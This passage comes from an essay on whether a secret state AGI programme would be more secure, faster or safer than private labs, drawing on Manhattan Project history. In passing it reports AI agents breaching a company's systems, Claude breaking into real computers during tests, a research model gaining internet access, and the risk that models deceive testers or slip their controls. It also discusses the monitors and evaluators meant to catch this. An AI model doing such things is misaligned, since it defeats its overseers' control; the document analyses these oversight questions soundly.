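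That month it also emerged that Cathedral, a security start-up, had broken into Anthropic's business systems. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's staff failed after a few days of trying, but then its AI agents found a way in through another company's software in less than 12 hours. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job-offer data, and internal messages. Anthropic said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity, that it cut off access the same day, and that no weights or source code were affected.

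The two October incidents show how a programme could reveal its progress even if its weights stayed safe, though neither shows that a spy could have taken a model. Executives discuss test results and launch dates in meetings, and job offers reveal which specialists a laboratory needs. A state could move meetings and recruitment into secure buildings too, but it would then have to protect the conversations of everyone who managed, supplied or paid for the programme.

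Employees may also disclose information because they object to what their employer is doing. Geo News' *FBI arrests Saudi national working at OpenAI over covert recording device* (2026) mentions that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers after accusing them of breaking its rules on sensitive information. In a secret state programme, a similar accusation could lead to prison.

### How long a secret lead would last

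Even a programme that kept all its secrets would face rivals doing their own research. In September 1944 two of the Manhattan Project's senior scientific administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that another advanced country could catch up in three or four years. Their estimate proved much closer than that of General Leslie Groves, the project's director, who thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years.

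The public AI market gives a rough idea of how fast rivals now catch up. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* ("How do Chinese-led open-source AI models compare with proprietary ones?") summarises a comparison by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka. On 3 December 2026 the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on a fixed index of ability. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. Other open models were mostly two to six months behind on the day of their release.

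Other measures give longer gaps. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the delay in hacking ability at more than half a year. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, so public scores may make open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

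A secret programme could probably stay ahead for longer than these figures suggest, because rivals learn from the models that companies release. The blogger thezvi judged in *On Kimi K3* that Moonshot had trained an earlier Kimi model partly on answers from Claude, though he thought this explained only part of the model's ability. Rivals could not collect answers from a hidden model, and its developers would publish no papers for them to study. If the programme had merged several laboratories, it might have far more chips than any competitor.

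One successful theft could remove most of a secret programme's lead overnight. Companies outside the programme would also keep improving their models, so the public might catch up as well as China. A secret lead of several months to a year or two therefore seems much more likely than another four-year monopoly, though nobody has a good way to measure it.

A lead of only a few months may be too short for some of what supporters want to do with it. It would not cover the six months of safety testing in Davidson and Hadshar's example. But a short lead may matter more as AI speeds up research. thezvi remarked that Chinese models were fewer months behind than before, but that "the months are denser now". If AI systems did most of the work of designing their successors, a few months might make a large difference in ability.

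### What secrecy costs

Secrecy slows research because people cannot use results they don't know about. From 1941 the US Navy worked on its own method of enriching uranium, but Roosevelt had excluded the Navy from the Manhattan Project, and the two efforts had little contact. Oppenheimer did not realise until the spring of 1944 that the Navy's method could help the Army's plants, and Groves was building a factory to use it that summer. In a compartmentalised AI programme, one team might spend weeks of computing time on an idea that another had already found useless.

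The strictest security would also restrict how the programme trained its models. Under the draft SL5 standard, large amounts of data could travel between enclaves only on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make it impossible to spread a training run over several sites in the usual way. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should be able to access the weights. Some wanted no more than a few dozen, and others thought such a limit unnecessary or impractical.

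A secret programme would also learn less from outsiders. Companies discover faults when millions of customers use their products, and outside researchers find faults too. In June 2026, a researcher at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. A government could hire testers, but it would have far fewer of them. The programme could still read everything that other laboratories published, so it would fall behind only in what it had to discover for itself.

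Recruitment might suffer most. Harris and Harris warn that Chinese nationals are a large fraction of the researchers at America's leading laboratories, and that China pressures people with relatives there, including American citizens. Excluding these researchers would remove some possible spies, but also many people the programme needed. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he led the team that built the first nuclear reactor in 1942. A rule that admitted only American citizens would have excluded Fermi along with the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs, but it would have admitted Theodore Hall, an American who also spied for the Soviet Union.

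Excluded scientists may also go to work for a rival. In 1950 the United States withdrew the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at Caltech, because it suspected him of being a communist. It stopped him from leaving for five years, then let him go to China, where he led the country's missile programme.

In 1997 a bipartisan commission chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan concluded that the government would protect its important secrets better if it kept fewer of them. Officials were then creating about 400,000 new Top Secret items a year. In an AI programme, the weights are the best candidate for strict protection, because they are valuable, difficult to copy quickly, and most staff need to use them only through software that controls access. The government could guard the weights closely and still announce that the programme existed, what it cost and who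 ran it. Rival states would probably learn of a large programme anyway, so secrecy about its existence would mostly keep voters, legislators and the scientists the government hoped to recruit from knowing about it.

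## Would one state programme be faster?

A state AI programme would have to overtake private companies that already spend far more, relative to the economy, than the Manhattan Project did at its peak. Supporters often expect a state programme to be faster because the Manhattan Project tested a bomb only three years after Roosevelt approved full-scale work, but no company was racing to build a bomb in 1942.

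### What the Manhattan Project and Apollo took

The Manhattan Project cost about $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). It was originally expected to cost about $148 million and end in 1944. More than 90 per cent of the money went on plants and materials for making enriched uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs, took about 4 per cent. In its most expensive year, the project used 0.4 per cent of national output.

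The government was slow to begin. Einstein signed his letter to Roosevelt in August 1939, but Roosevelt did not approve the full-scale plan until June 1942, nearly halfway through the six years between the letter and the first test. Some of the delay was neglect. In 1941 Lyman Briggs, who chaired the government's uranium committee, received the British findings that a bomb was feasible and locked them in a safe. Mark Oliphant, an Australian member of the British committee, flew to the United States in late August and discovered that key American physicists had never seen them. After June 1942, the project took only 37 months to build the plants, design two kinds of bomb and test one.

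Apollo took longer. President Kennedy asked in April 1961 whether the United States could beat the Soviet Union to the Moon, and astronauts landed there in July 1969. The programme also peaked at 0.4 per cent of national output. NASA put its total cost at $19.4 billion, while Dreier, in *A new accounting for Apollo*, adds buildings, salaries and overheads and gets $25.8 billion. The country spent the equivalent of $338 billion in today's money on its human lunar programme over 13 years, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*

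The Congressional Research Service compared the Manhattan Project and Apollo with federal energy research after the 1973 oil crisis, which cost more in total but is generally considered less successful. The bomb and the Moon landing each had a single clear goal, and the government was the only customer. Energy research had several conflicting goals, and its products had to sell. An AGI project would fall somewhere in between, because a government could be its main customer but "AGI" is a much vaguer target than a Moon landing, as the USCC showed when it defined the term in two incompatible ways.

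### What companies already spend

*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the share of the economy spent on the Manhattan Project at its peak would now be about $122 billion a year. Its figure for the Apollo years is $244 billion, but that covers all of NASA's spending, not just the Moon programme.

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend on buildings and equipment.

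| | Share of US output | Equivalent a year today |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | 0.4% | $122 billion |
| Apollo, peak year | 0.4% | $122 billion |
| All of NASA, peak year | 0.8% | $244 billion |
| The four companies, 2026 | More than 2% | $720–740 billion |

The companies' total includes spending abroad and on some things unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. But even half of that total would be about three times the Manhattan Project's peak share. The table leaves out SpaceX, which plans to spend $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* ("Tech giants lose $900 billion in market value because of AI"), which summarises a Financial Times report.

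A state could still matter if private money ran out. In the third quarter of 2026, Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more cash than they took in, after a surplus of $36.4 billion a year earlier. Investors reacted by cutting almost $900 billion from the value of the big technology companies. But *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast as the Housing* (Slok, 2026) reported in August that forecasters expected the largest data-centre companies to spend about 3 per cent of national output every year from 2027 to 2029. If the forecasters are right, companies will not need the government's money, but if investors stop providing money, a government might be the only body able to keep building at this rate.

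### How large a training run could a national project reach?

Engineers measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵. In July 2025 Berg and Ho estimated that a national project could train a model with 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times as many. An earlier Epoch AI report examined whether companies could reach roughly that size by the end of the decade if the computing used in the largest runs kept growing fourfold a year.

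Berg and Ho reached the estimate in two ways. The first starts from a budget of $244 billion a year for three years. They assumed that four-fifths of the money would buy hardware, that a dollar would buy 30 per cent more computing each year, and that the chips would then work on a single run for 100 days at 40 per cent of their top speed. That gives 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. The second starts from their projections of Nvidia's sales and the American share of the world's AI computing. If the government brought most of the country's AI chips into one project, the project would have the equivalent of 27 million Nvidia H100 chips, enough for about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days.

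Those chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought the government could find that much, because companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027. Much of that capacity was meant for data centres, so the project would take some of its electricity from the companies it was trying to outpace.

A budget of $244 billion a year looked enormous in 2025 because it roughly matched what Berg and Ho expected the whole country to spend on AI hardware. By 2026 it was only about a third of what four companies together were spending on buildings and equipment. The government would now be one of several large buyers competing for the same chips. Short supply is already delaying even rich companies. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its planned spending by $5 billion in October because of delays in getting capacity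 from other firms.

No such project began in 2025 or 2026, so one that started in January 2027 would have one year to buy what Berg and Ho spread over three years. It could probably meet their date only by taking over chips that companies had already installed. The spending boom has made that option more powerful by increasing the number of chips available to take.

Berg and Ho also give reasons why the estimate might be too high. Engineers normally work up to a very large run through smaller experiments, and more money does little to shorten these experiments. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more staff than expected, perhaps partly for this reason. A war over Taiwan might persuade the US government to start a project, but it would also cut off the supply of chips.

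### What pooling would gain

A merger's most immediate benefit would be to put several companies' chips behind one training run. Suppose the largest run today uses an amount of computing *C*, and that this grows by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years, the largest run will use *C* × *g*^*t*. If the government pools the chips, it can start a run of *k* × *C* at once. A company would have reached that size anyway when *g*^*t* equalled *k*, so the merger saves

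*t* = ln *k* / ln *g* years.

If pooling triples the computing and growth is fivefold a year, the gain is 1.10 / 1.61 = 0.68 years, or about eight months. Berg and Ho thought pooling would multiply the largest project's computing by four or five. With growth of fourfold a year, that gives a gain of 12 to 14 months. The table shows the gain in months for other values.

| Computing after pooling | Growth of 3× a year | Growth of 4× a year | Growth of 5× a year |
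|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 times | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| 5 times | 18 | 14 | 12 |

Pooling gains less when computing is growing quickly, because a company would soon have reached the same size by itself.

The value of *k* is easy to overestimate. The laboratories use many of their chips to serve customers, and a government that took all the chips would shut down services that businesses depend on. If a merger tripled the chips but half of them had to keep serving customers, *k* would be 1.5 and the gain would be three months. The chips are also in different places, and Google's own chips need different software from Nvidia's.

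The merger would take time. If reorganisation stopped the largest runs for six months, an eight-month gain would shrink to two. Anthropic's facilities went through 18 months of vetting before they received Top Secret clearance. A government could let people work while it checked them, but a spy might then steal what he wanted before the checks were finished. Some researchers would resign rather than move to a secure site, taking with them knowledge of how to keep a huge training run from failing.

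A lasting slowdown would do more damage than a single delay. Suppose the merged project starts with three times the computing power, but its computing power then grows threefold a year when competing companies' would have grown fivefold. Its advantage disappears after ln 3 / (ln 5 − ln 3) years, which is a little over two years. If growth also halts for the first six months, the advantage disappears about 13 months after the merger.

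The formula leaves out the benefit of the laboratories sharing their methods. Each has probably found improvements that the others lack, and combining these improvements might help as much as combining the chips. Strict compartmentalisation would reduce this benefit, as it did when the Army and the Navy worked separately on enriching uranium.

### What slows a state down, and what it can override

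A merged project would face bureaucracy and the loss of foreign researchers. Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought also think it might be less inventive than several projects, and that China might try to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan.

A single project might be worse at invention than competing companies, because companies try different approaches while one project's managers might choose a single approach and be wrong. The Manhattan Project avoided this by backing five methods of making fissile material at once, since its planners could not tell which would work. In 1944 scientists at Los Alamos confirmed that plutonium from the Hanford reactors would not work in a gun-type bomb. They turned to implosion, a more difficult design that had been a low-priority fallback, and tested it successfully the next year.

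An AI project could also back several approaches, but it would have to divide its chips among them. If a merger tripled the computing available for a single run, and the project then tried three approaches at full scale, each would get a third of the computing and be no larger than a run before the merger. Small experiments need much less computing, so the managers could test many ideas that way, but some methods may show their value only at full scale.

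The best argument that a state programme would be faster is that a state can remove obstacles that companies cannot. The Manhattan Project could claim AAA priority, which put its orders for scarce materials ahead of everyone else's. Copper was short, so the Treasury lent the project more than 13,000 tonnes of silver for the magnets at Oak Ridge. The Army made families leave the land it wanted. In February 1944, congressional leaders gave the War Department what the Congressional Research Service calls essentially a "blank check", although they knew almost nothing about the work.

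Similar help might matter most for electricity. Very large power stations have usually taken about five years to build, and a government could shorten this by waiving permits or giving a project priority for equipment. It could do less to speed up data centres, since companies already build them very quickly. Elon Musk's xAI built its Colossus cluster in just over four months, while Berg and Ho note that people usually consider 16 months impressive for such a project.

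The government could also give companies permits, land and electricity without merging them or making their work secret. Only pooling chips and methods requires a merger. On present figures, pooling would probably save several months to a year, but ordinary difficulties in combining rival organisations could use up most of that time. Aschenbrenner's hope that a single project would have months to spare for safety work therefore depends on an unusually smooth merger, or on private investment falling so far that only the state can pay.

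### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, which Trump created by executive order on 24 November 2025, is the closest thing to a national AI project that the United States has announced. The Department of Energy runs it through all 17 of its national laboratories, including those that work on nuclear weapons, according to its *DOE Genesis Mission Launched* (2026). The mission's director, Darío Gil, wants to double the productivity of American research and development within ten years. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* reports him saying that the country spends about a trillion dollars a year on that research.

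Genesis is mainly a programme for using AI in science. The executive order compared it to the Manhattan Project, but IFP's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* points out that the Manhattan Project had one goal, whereas Genesis started with 26. They include fusion power, forecasts of water supplies and the clean-up of nuclear waste. By July there were 33, including faster design of weapons components, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). In FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, Gil described the programme as "AI for something — for science, for engineering". The Department of Energy now talks of harnessing "Super Intelligence", but the administration uses that term for AI in general.

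The AI companies in the programme remain separate and decide for themselves what to train. They contribute computing and access to their models, which scientists use with government data and supercomputers. Some of the scientists will train specialised models, for example on records of nuclear clean-up. Teams from laboratories, universities and companies compete for grants, and they usually keep the rights to what they invent. Officials had chosen 297 projects from more than 5,000 proposals by November 2026. They announce the challenges publicly, though work at the weapons laboratories may well be classified.

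Genesis is also far too small to compete at the frontier. *Genesis Mission* (Myshatyn, 2026) puts the department's supercomputers at just over 4 × 10²¹ low-precision operations a second, on about 230 megawatts. A 100-day training run using all of them at 40 per cent of that speed would complete about 1.4 × 10²⁸ operations, or 7 per cent of Berg and Ho's national run. Federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to Genesis, which Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spend in a little over two days. IFP suggests the department might do better coordinating other people's computing than trying to lead with its own.

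Genesis also lacks the Manhattan Project's freedom to spend. The White House asked for $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office at the department, and both houses of Congress rejected the request, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. A Senate draft offered about $468 million for work related to Genesis. Meanwhile, the department was operating at the previous year's funding level under a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December. Gil said the programme was "limited by funding". IFP warns that narrowing the programme's goals would also be hard, because members of Congress may resist if a laboratory in their own state loses out.

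## Would secrecy make development safer?

A lead of a few months makes AI safer only if the leading developer uses the time to test its models and fix any faults. Supporters of a state programme think officials could do this more easily than companies because officials would have no customers waiting for the next model. But secrecy could also let the government hide the programme's failures.

### What a government could do more easily

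Caution costs companies money. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* quotes Dario Amodei's reply to a critic, which says that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't release them generally until June, once it had stronger safeguards against hacking. He thinks the company probably lost a large part of its several-month lead by waiting. A government that used its models only for research and defence would lose no sales from such a delay.

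Competition can also weaken a company's safety rules. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that Anthropic's policy let the company relax its safeguards if a less careful developer was overtaking it. A single project could draw up one list of dangerous abilities and stop work if a model showed any of them, and no domestic competitor could gain by ignoring the list.

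Secrecy itself might also make development safer. Methods that speed up AI research are as useful to reckless developers as to careful ones, so a programme that kept such methods secret could slow reckless developers down.

Secret state work can be safe. The US Navy has run nuclear reactors since the 1950s with no known reactor accident, although it classifies much of their design. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the programme for three decades, was known for his strictness about training. Civilian nuclear regulators with security clearances review new designs.

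But governments also face deadlines. President Truman was due to meet Stalin at Potsdam on 17 July 1945, and Groves wanted to test the atomic bomb before then. The project's chief meteorologist objected to 16 July because he expected bad weather, but Groves kept the date. Thunderstorms came that night, and rain could have washed radioactive fallout onto people nearby. The team set off the bomb an hour and a half late, after the meteorologist forecast that the weather would clear. A summit, an election or an alarming intelligence report could put similar pressure on an AI programme.

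### Could the bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In July 1942 Oppenheimer gathered a few theoretical physicists in Berkeley to work out how an atomic bomb might behave. One of them, Edward Teller, suggested that its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse together. If each fusion released enough energy to cause more, the reaction could spread around the world. Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to travel to Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile another of the physicists, Hans Bethe, found mistaken assumptions in Teller's calculations and concluded that it would not happen.

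Teller and two colleagues, Emil Konopinski and C. Marvin, later set out the calculation in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946). They compared the energy that burning nitrogen would produce with the energy that the hot gas would lose as radiation:

safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy production

A fire can spread only if the safety factor is below 1. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists assumed a rate close to the highest that seemed possible. Even then, the safety factor never fell below about 1.6. It reached that minimum at more than 100 billion degrees, roughly a thousand times hotter than an atomic bomb, and was much higher at lower temperatures. They still thought further work was "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

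Before the first atomic test, only people working on the project checked the calculation of whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Congress and the public knew nothing about it. Compton described the worry in a 1956 memoir, and the government declassified the 1946 paper only in the 1970s. The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959, after interviewing Compton, that the scientists would have stopped if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. Bethe insisted that they had ruled it out altogether. But when James Conant saw the flash of the test, he thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire.

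This case gives some support to people who would trust a secret programme. A junior colleague's worry reached the leadership quickly, and the scientists investigated it and got the right answer. But bomb designers from the same laboratory later got a different calculation badly wrong. They assumed that lithium-7, an ingredient of a new hydrogen bomb, would add almost nothing to the explosion. They expected about 6 megatons, but the bomb produced 15 when it was detonated on 1 March 1954. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that year. Only people with access to the classified design could have caught the mistake in time.

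AI developers are in a worse position than Teller and his colleagues because they have no equivalent of the highest possible reaction rate. Nobody can calculate an upper limit on what a new model will be able to do, or prove that it has no harmful goals. Developers have to rely on tests and judgement, so they have more to gain from independent reviewers.

### Kyshtym and Sverdlovsk

On 29 September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a secret Soviet plutonium plant in the Urals, after its cooling system failed. Historians call this the Kyshtym disaster, after a nearby town, because the plant's own town was not on public maps. The cloud crossed an area where about 270,000 people lived. The authorities evacuated more than 10,000 of them, some after about a week and many much later, without telling them why. There is no reliable count of the deaths, and estimates of the cancers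 that followed differ widely.

The Soviet Union acknowledged the accident in 1989, almost 32 years later. Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, had described it in a British magazine in 1976, but the head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority called his account rubbish. Scientists at Oak Ridge then reconstructed much of what had happened from Soviet research papers on contaminated lakes and from maps from which about 30 villages had disappeared. The CIA had known of an accident since around 1960 but had said nothing in public. Engineers elsewhere who stored similar waste therefore went almost two decades without a useful warning.

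In April 1979 a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air, and at least 66 people died. The laboratory was part of a biological weapons programme that the Soviet Union had promised by treaty not to have. The army did not tell local doctors what they were treating, and a pathologist identified anthrax only about a week after the release. Officials blamed infected meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records.

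American intelligence suspected the truth within a year, but some independent experts, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the story about meat plausible. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in May 1992, 13 years after the release, that the military was responsible. Meselson's team then investigated in the city, mapped where the victims had been, and found that most had spent the same day in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Two local pathologists had also kept notes and tissue samples hidden from the KGB.

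A democracy is more likely to discover such things, but doing so can take decades. In December 1949 the American plutonium plant at Hanford deliberately released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine in an experiment connected with detecting Soviet plutonium production. People living downwind learned about it in 1986, after citizens and journalists pressed the government for its records.

An AI programme could hide some failures more easily than any of these. If a model deceived its testers, or briefly escaped its controls without doing damage, there would be no contaminated lakes or hospital patients for outsiders to find.

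### What outsiders can learn about AI companies

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, tests AI models and reviews their developers' claims about risk. Its October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

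The reviewers had read an internal version of Anthropic's report, which included examples missing from the public version. Because of those examples, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have been too optimistic. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

Outside reviewers also catch ordinary mistakes. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" in a staff survey, which was part of the company's case that its models could not automate research in any field. METR accepted the conclusion anyway, partly because it had its own test results and nobody outside the company had reported seeing the model automate research in an important field. In a secret programme, the absence of such reports would not be evidence, since nobody outside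 the programme would be using the model.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude broke into real computer systems during hacking tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but somebody had set up the test wrongly. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, found three of the cases. Its staff found the records that led to the fourth while collecting material for METR. The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing similar or worse.

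Some disclosures come from the companies' own reviews. Anthropic's August risk report revealed that the company had overlooked a gap in its filters for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's guide to the document. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi lists other problems from the company's report, including AI agents that worked unmonitored with access to sensitive resources.

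OpenAI likewise published an account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), of why it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company now trains frontier models without a live connection and has its strongest models continually test the barriers. A central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Readers have to take OpenAI's word for much of this, but competitors can copy the measures, and critics can ask whether eleven days was long enough. The pause also shows that a company can stop, at least briefly, without a government taking it over.

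### Evaluators inside the companies

In October Anthropic gave six METR employees much the same access to its premises and researchers as its own staff have. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced a similar scheme with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

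The comparison with bank examiners is generous to the evaluators, because examiners have legal powers while the evaluators depend on company policy. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff and close social ties to the company, and Anthropic could take away any authority it has. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered a job to a METR researcher during one study. The researcher declined, and METR has since tightened its rules.

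That study was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that its AI was improving very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other developers how to go faster. His argument is serious, and officials could use it to justify classifying almost anything about AI research.

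Later in November, OpenAI published its own figures, which showed only a small acceleration. Outsiders cannot yet explain the difference, but they know about it and can ask both companies for more evidence. A merged secret programme would have only one set of figures and nobody outside to question them.

### What classification would remove

A government could still let evaluators in. It could give METR's staff security clearances and show them everything that Anthropic redacted, so they might see more than they do now. The main loss would be that they could publish less.

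Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody yet has a settled method for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, so an evaluator's verdict is worth little without the evidence behind it. When evaluators publish their evidence, competing developers can learn which safety methods work, and scientists outside the industry, who gain less than its employees do from going faster, can join the debate. Anyone can also judge whether the evaluators did a good job or were too friendly to the company.

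A cleared evaluator could still warn officials, but the public would get none of these benefits. Classification might also make the evaluator's job harder, since an official who disliked a report could end the evaluator's access without the public learning that the report existed. METR currently has the right to reveal that Anthropic has redacted something and whether the redaction mattered. A secret programme would be unlikely to allow that.

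### Reports, pauses and dissent

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safety features for a government project, without taking a position on whether there should be one. The first would require technical teams to report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever a model showed an ability listed as dangerous, and each time "effective compute" grew by a set amount. Effective compute is a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computing. By her account, in 2025 OpenAI's safety policy required new tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase.

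Urgent warnings would travel over a channel modelled on CRITIC, which American agencies have used since 1959 to alert the president to threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

These reporting rules could work in secret, as CRITIC does. But strict compartmentalisation might prevent two teams from noticing that they had seen the same odd behaviour. And if officials thought a rival was about to win, they could raise the thresholds so that fewer results counted as dangerous.

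Any member of the technical staff could also halt a training run by asking one designated colleague. The project would keep that colleague away from the model so that the model could not manipulate them. Whoever asked for the halt might have to justify it in writing within an hour, and a longer pause would need approval from more senior people. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line.

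A secret programme could still halt its work briefly, since a short halt needs no outside help. A sense of emergency is a bigger threat to such a halt than secrecy. In January 1986 engineers at Morton Thiokol, a NASA contractor, advised against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in unusually cold weather. NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and seven astronauts died the next day. NASA had a launch schedule to keep even though it was a government agency. A presidential commission exposed the decision within months, partly through televised hearings that a classified programme could not have held.

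For slower disagreements, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a panel of three experts from outside the objector's chain of command. A representative could speak for the objector, who would remain anonymous. She also wants Congress to protect people who report a danger if they have a "reasonable belief" that reporting it would make a catastrophe less likely. Existing law for contractors requires a "substantial and specific danger", which would be hard to prove for an untested model.

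Secrecy would badly weaken protections for staff who raise concerns. If only a dozen people knew about a problem, their managers could probably guess who had complained. An objector who lost before a review panel would also have nowhere else to go. In October 2026 David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and publicly criticised the company's safety culture. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi quotes him calling for changes that go deeper than new rules or laws. If he had worked in a secret programme, he could not lawfully have explained why he left.

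### The board and its auditors

The most important feature is a civilian board of technical experts with binding authority from Congress. Each major step would need the board's approval: starting to train a model, moving to later stages of training, using the model inside the project, and giving it access to more systems. Before each step, the technical teams would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the step is safe enough. The riskiest steps would need a supermajority. The board would rule only on technical safety and leave strategy to others.

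Hastings-Woodhouse takes part of this design from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees nuclear weapons plants. The president appoints its members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three of the five can belong to one party. But the Energy Department can reject that board's recommendations. Her proposed board would be more like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which makes binding rules for reactors.

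Such a board could meet in secret, but the executive branch would control its members' clearances and much of the information they saw. Their independence might not last. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. If a president removed a member of an AI board for voting to stop a training run, the public might learn of the dismissal but not the reason. In an emergency, Congress could also take away the board's veto.

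Below the board, Hastings-Woodhouse wants two separate teams. An audit team, perhaps under a special inspector general, would check that staff followed the rules and look for ways the safety methods could fail. A risk team would estimate the chance of catastrophe before each step, so that the estimate did not come from the people who wanted to go ahead. She admits that nobody has a reliable way to make such estimates.

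Auditors with clearances could do this work in secret, as the Navy's outside reviewers do. They would be hard to find, because a merged project would already employ many of the people who understood its models. The US nuclear weapons programme has had two design laboratories since 1952, Los Alamos and Livermore, and each reviews the other's work under classification. An AI programme could partly solve the problem by paying for a similar second team, though it would have to give that team enough chips and access to test its rival's claims.

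### Rivals, inspections and automated research

A geopolitics division would follow other countries' progress and plan for crises such as stolen weights, a threat of war or an attempted coup inside the project. Hastings-Woodhouse would keep it separate from the people building the AI, who might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster. She thinks the Manhattan Project took more risks, including a small risk of igniting the atmosphere, because its leaders had misjudged German and Soviet progress. Bethe would have rejected the atmosphere example, but the general worry is sound, since proof that Germany was far behind did not slow the work at Los Alamos.

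Intelligence analysts are used to secrecy, so this division could work normally. But outside experts would find it harder to correct mistaken estimates, and officials seeking money for the project would have a reason to prefer the most frightening ones.

Another team would develop ways to check that countries were obeying a treaty on AI, such as chips that block forbidden computations. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes putting this team in a national laboratory outside the main project, with looser security so that it could work with foreigners. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to try out verification methods. Scientists could develop verification tools for AI openly while the main project stayed secret. But a government cannot invite inspectors into a project whose existence it denies, so to use the tools it would have to at least acknowledge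 the project.

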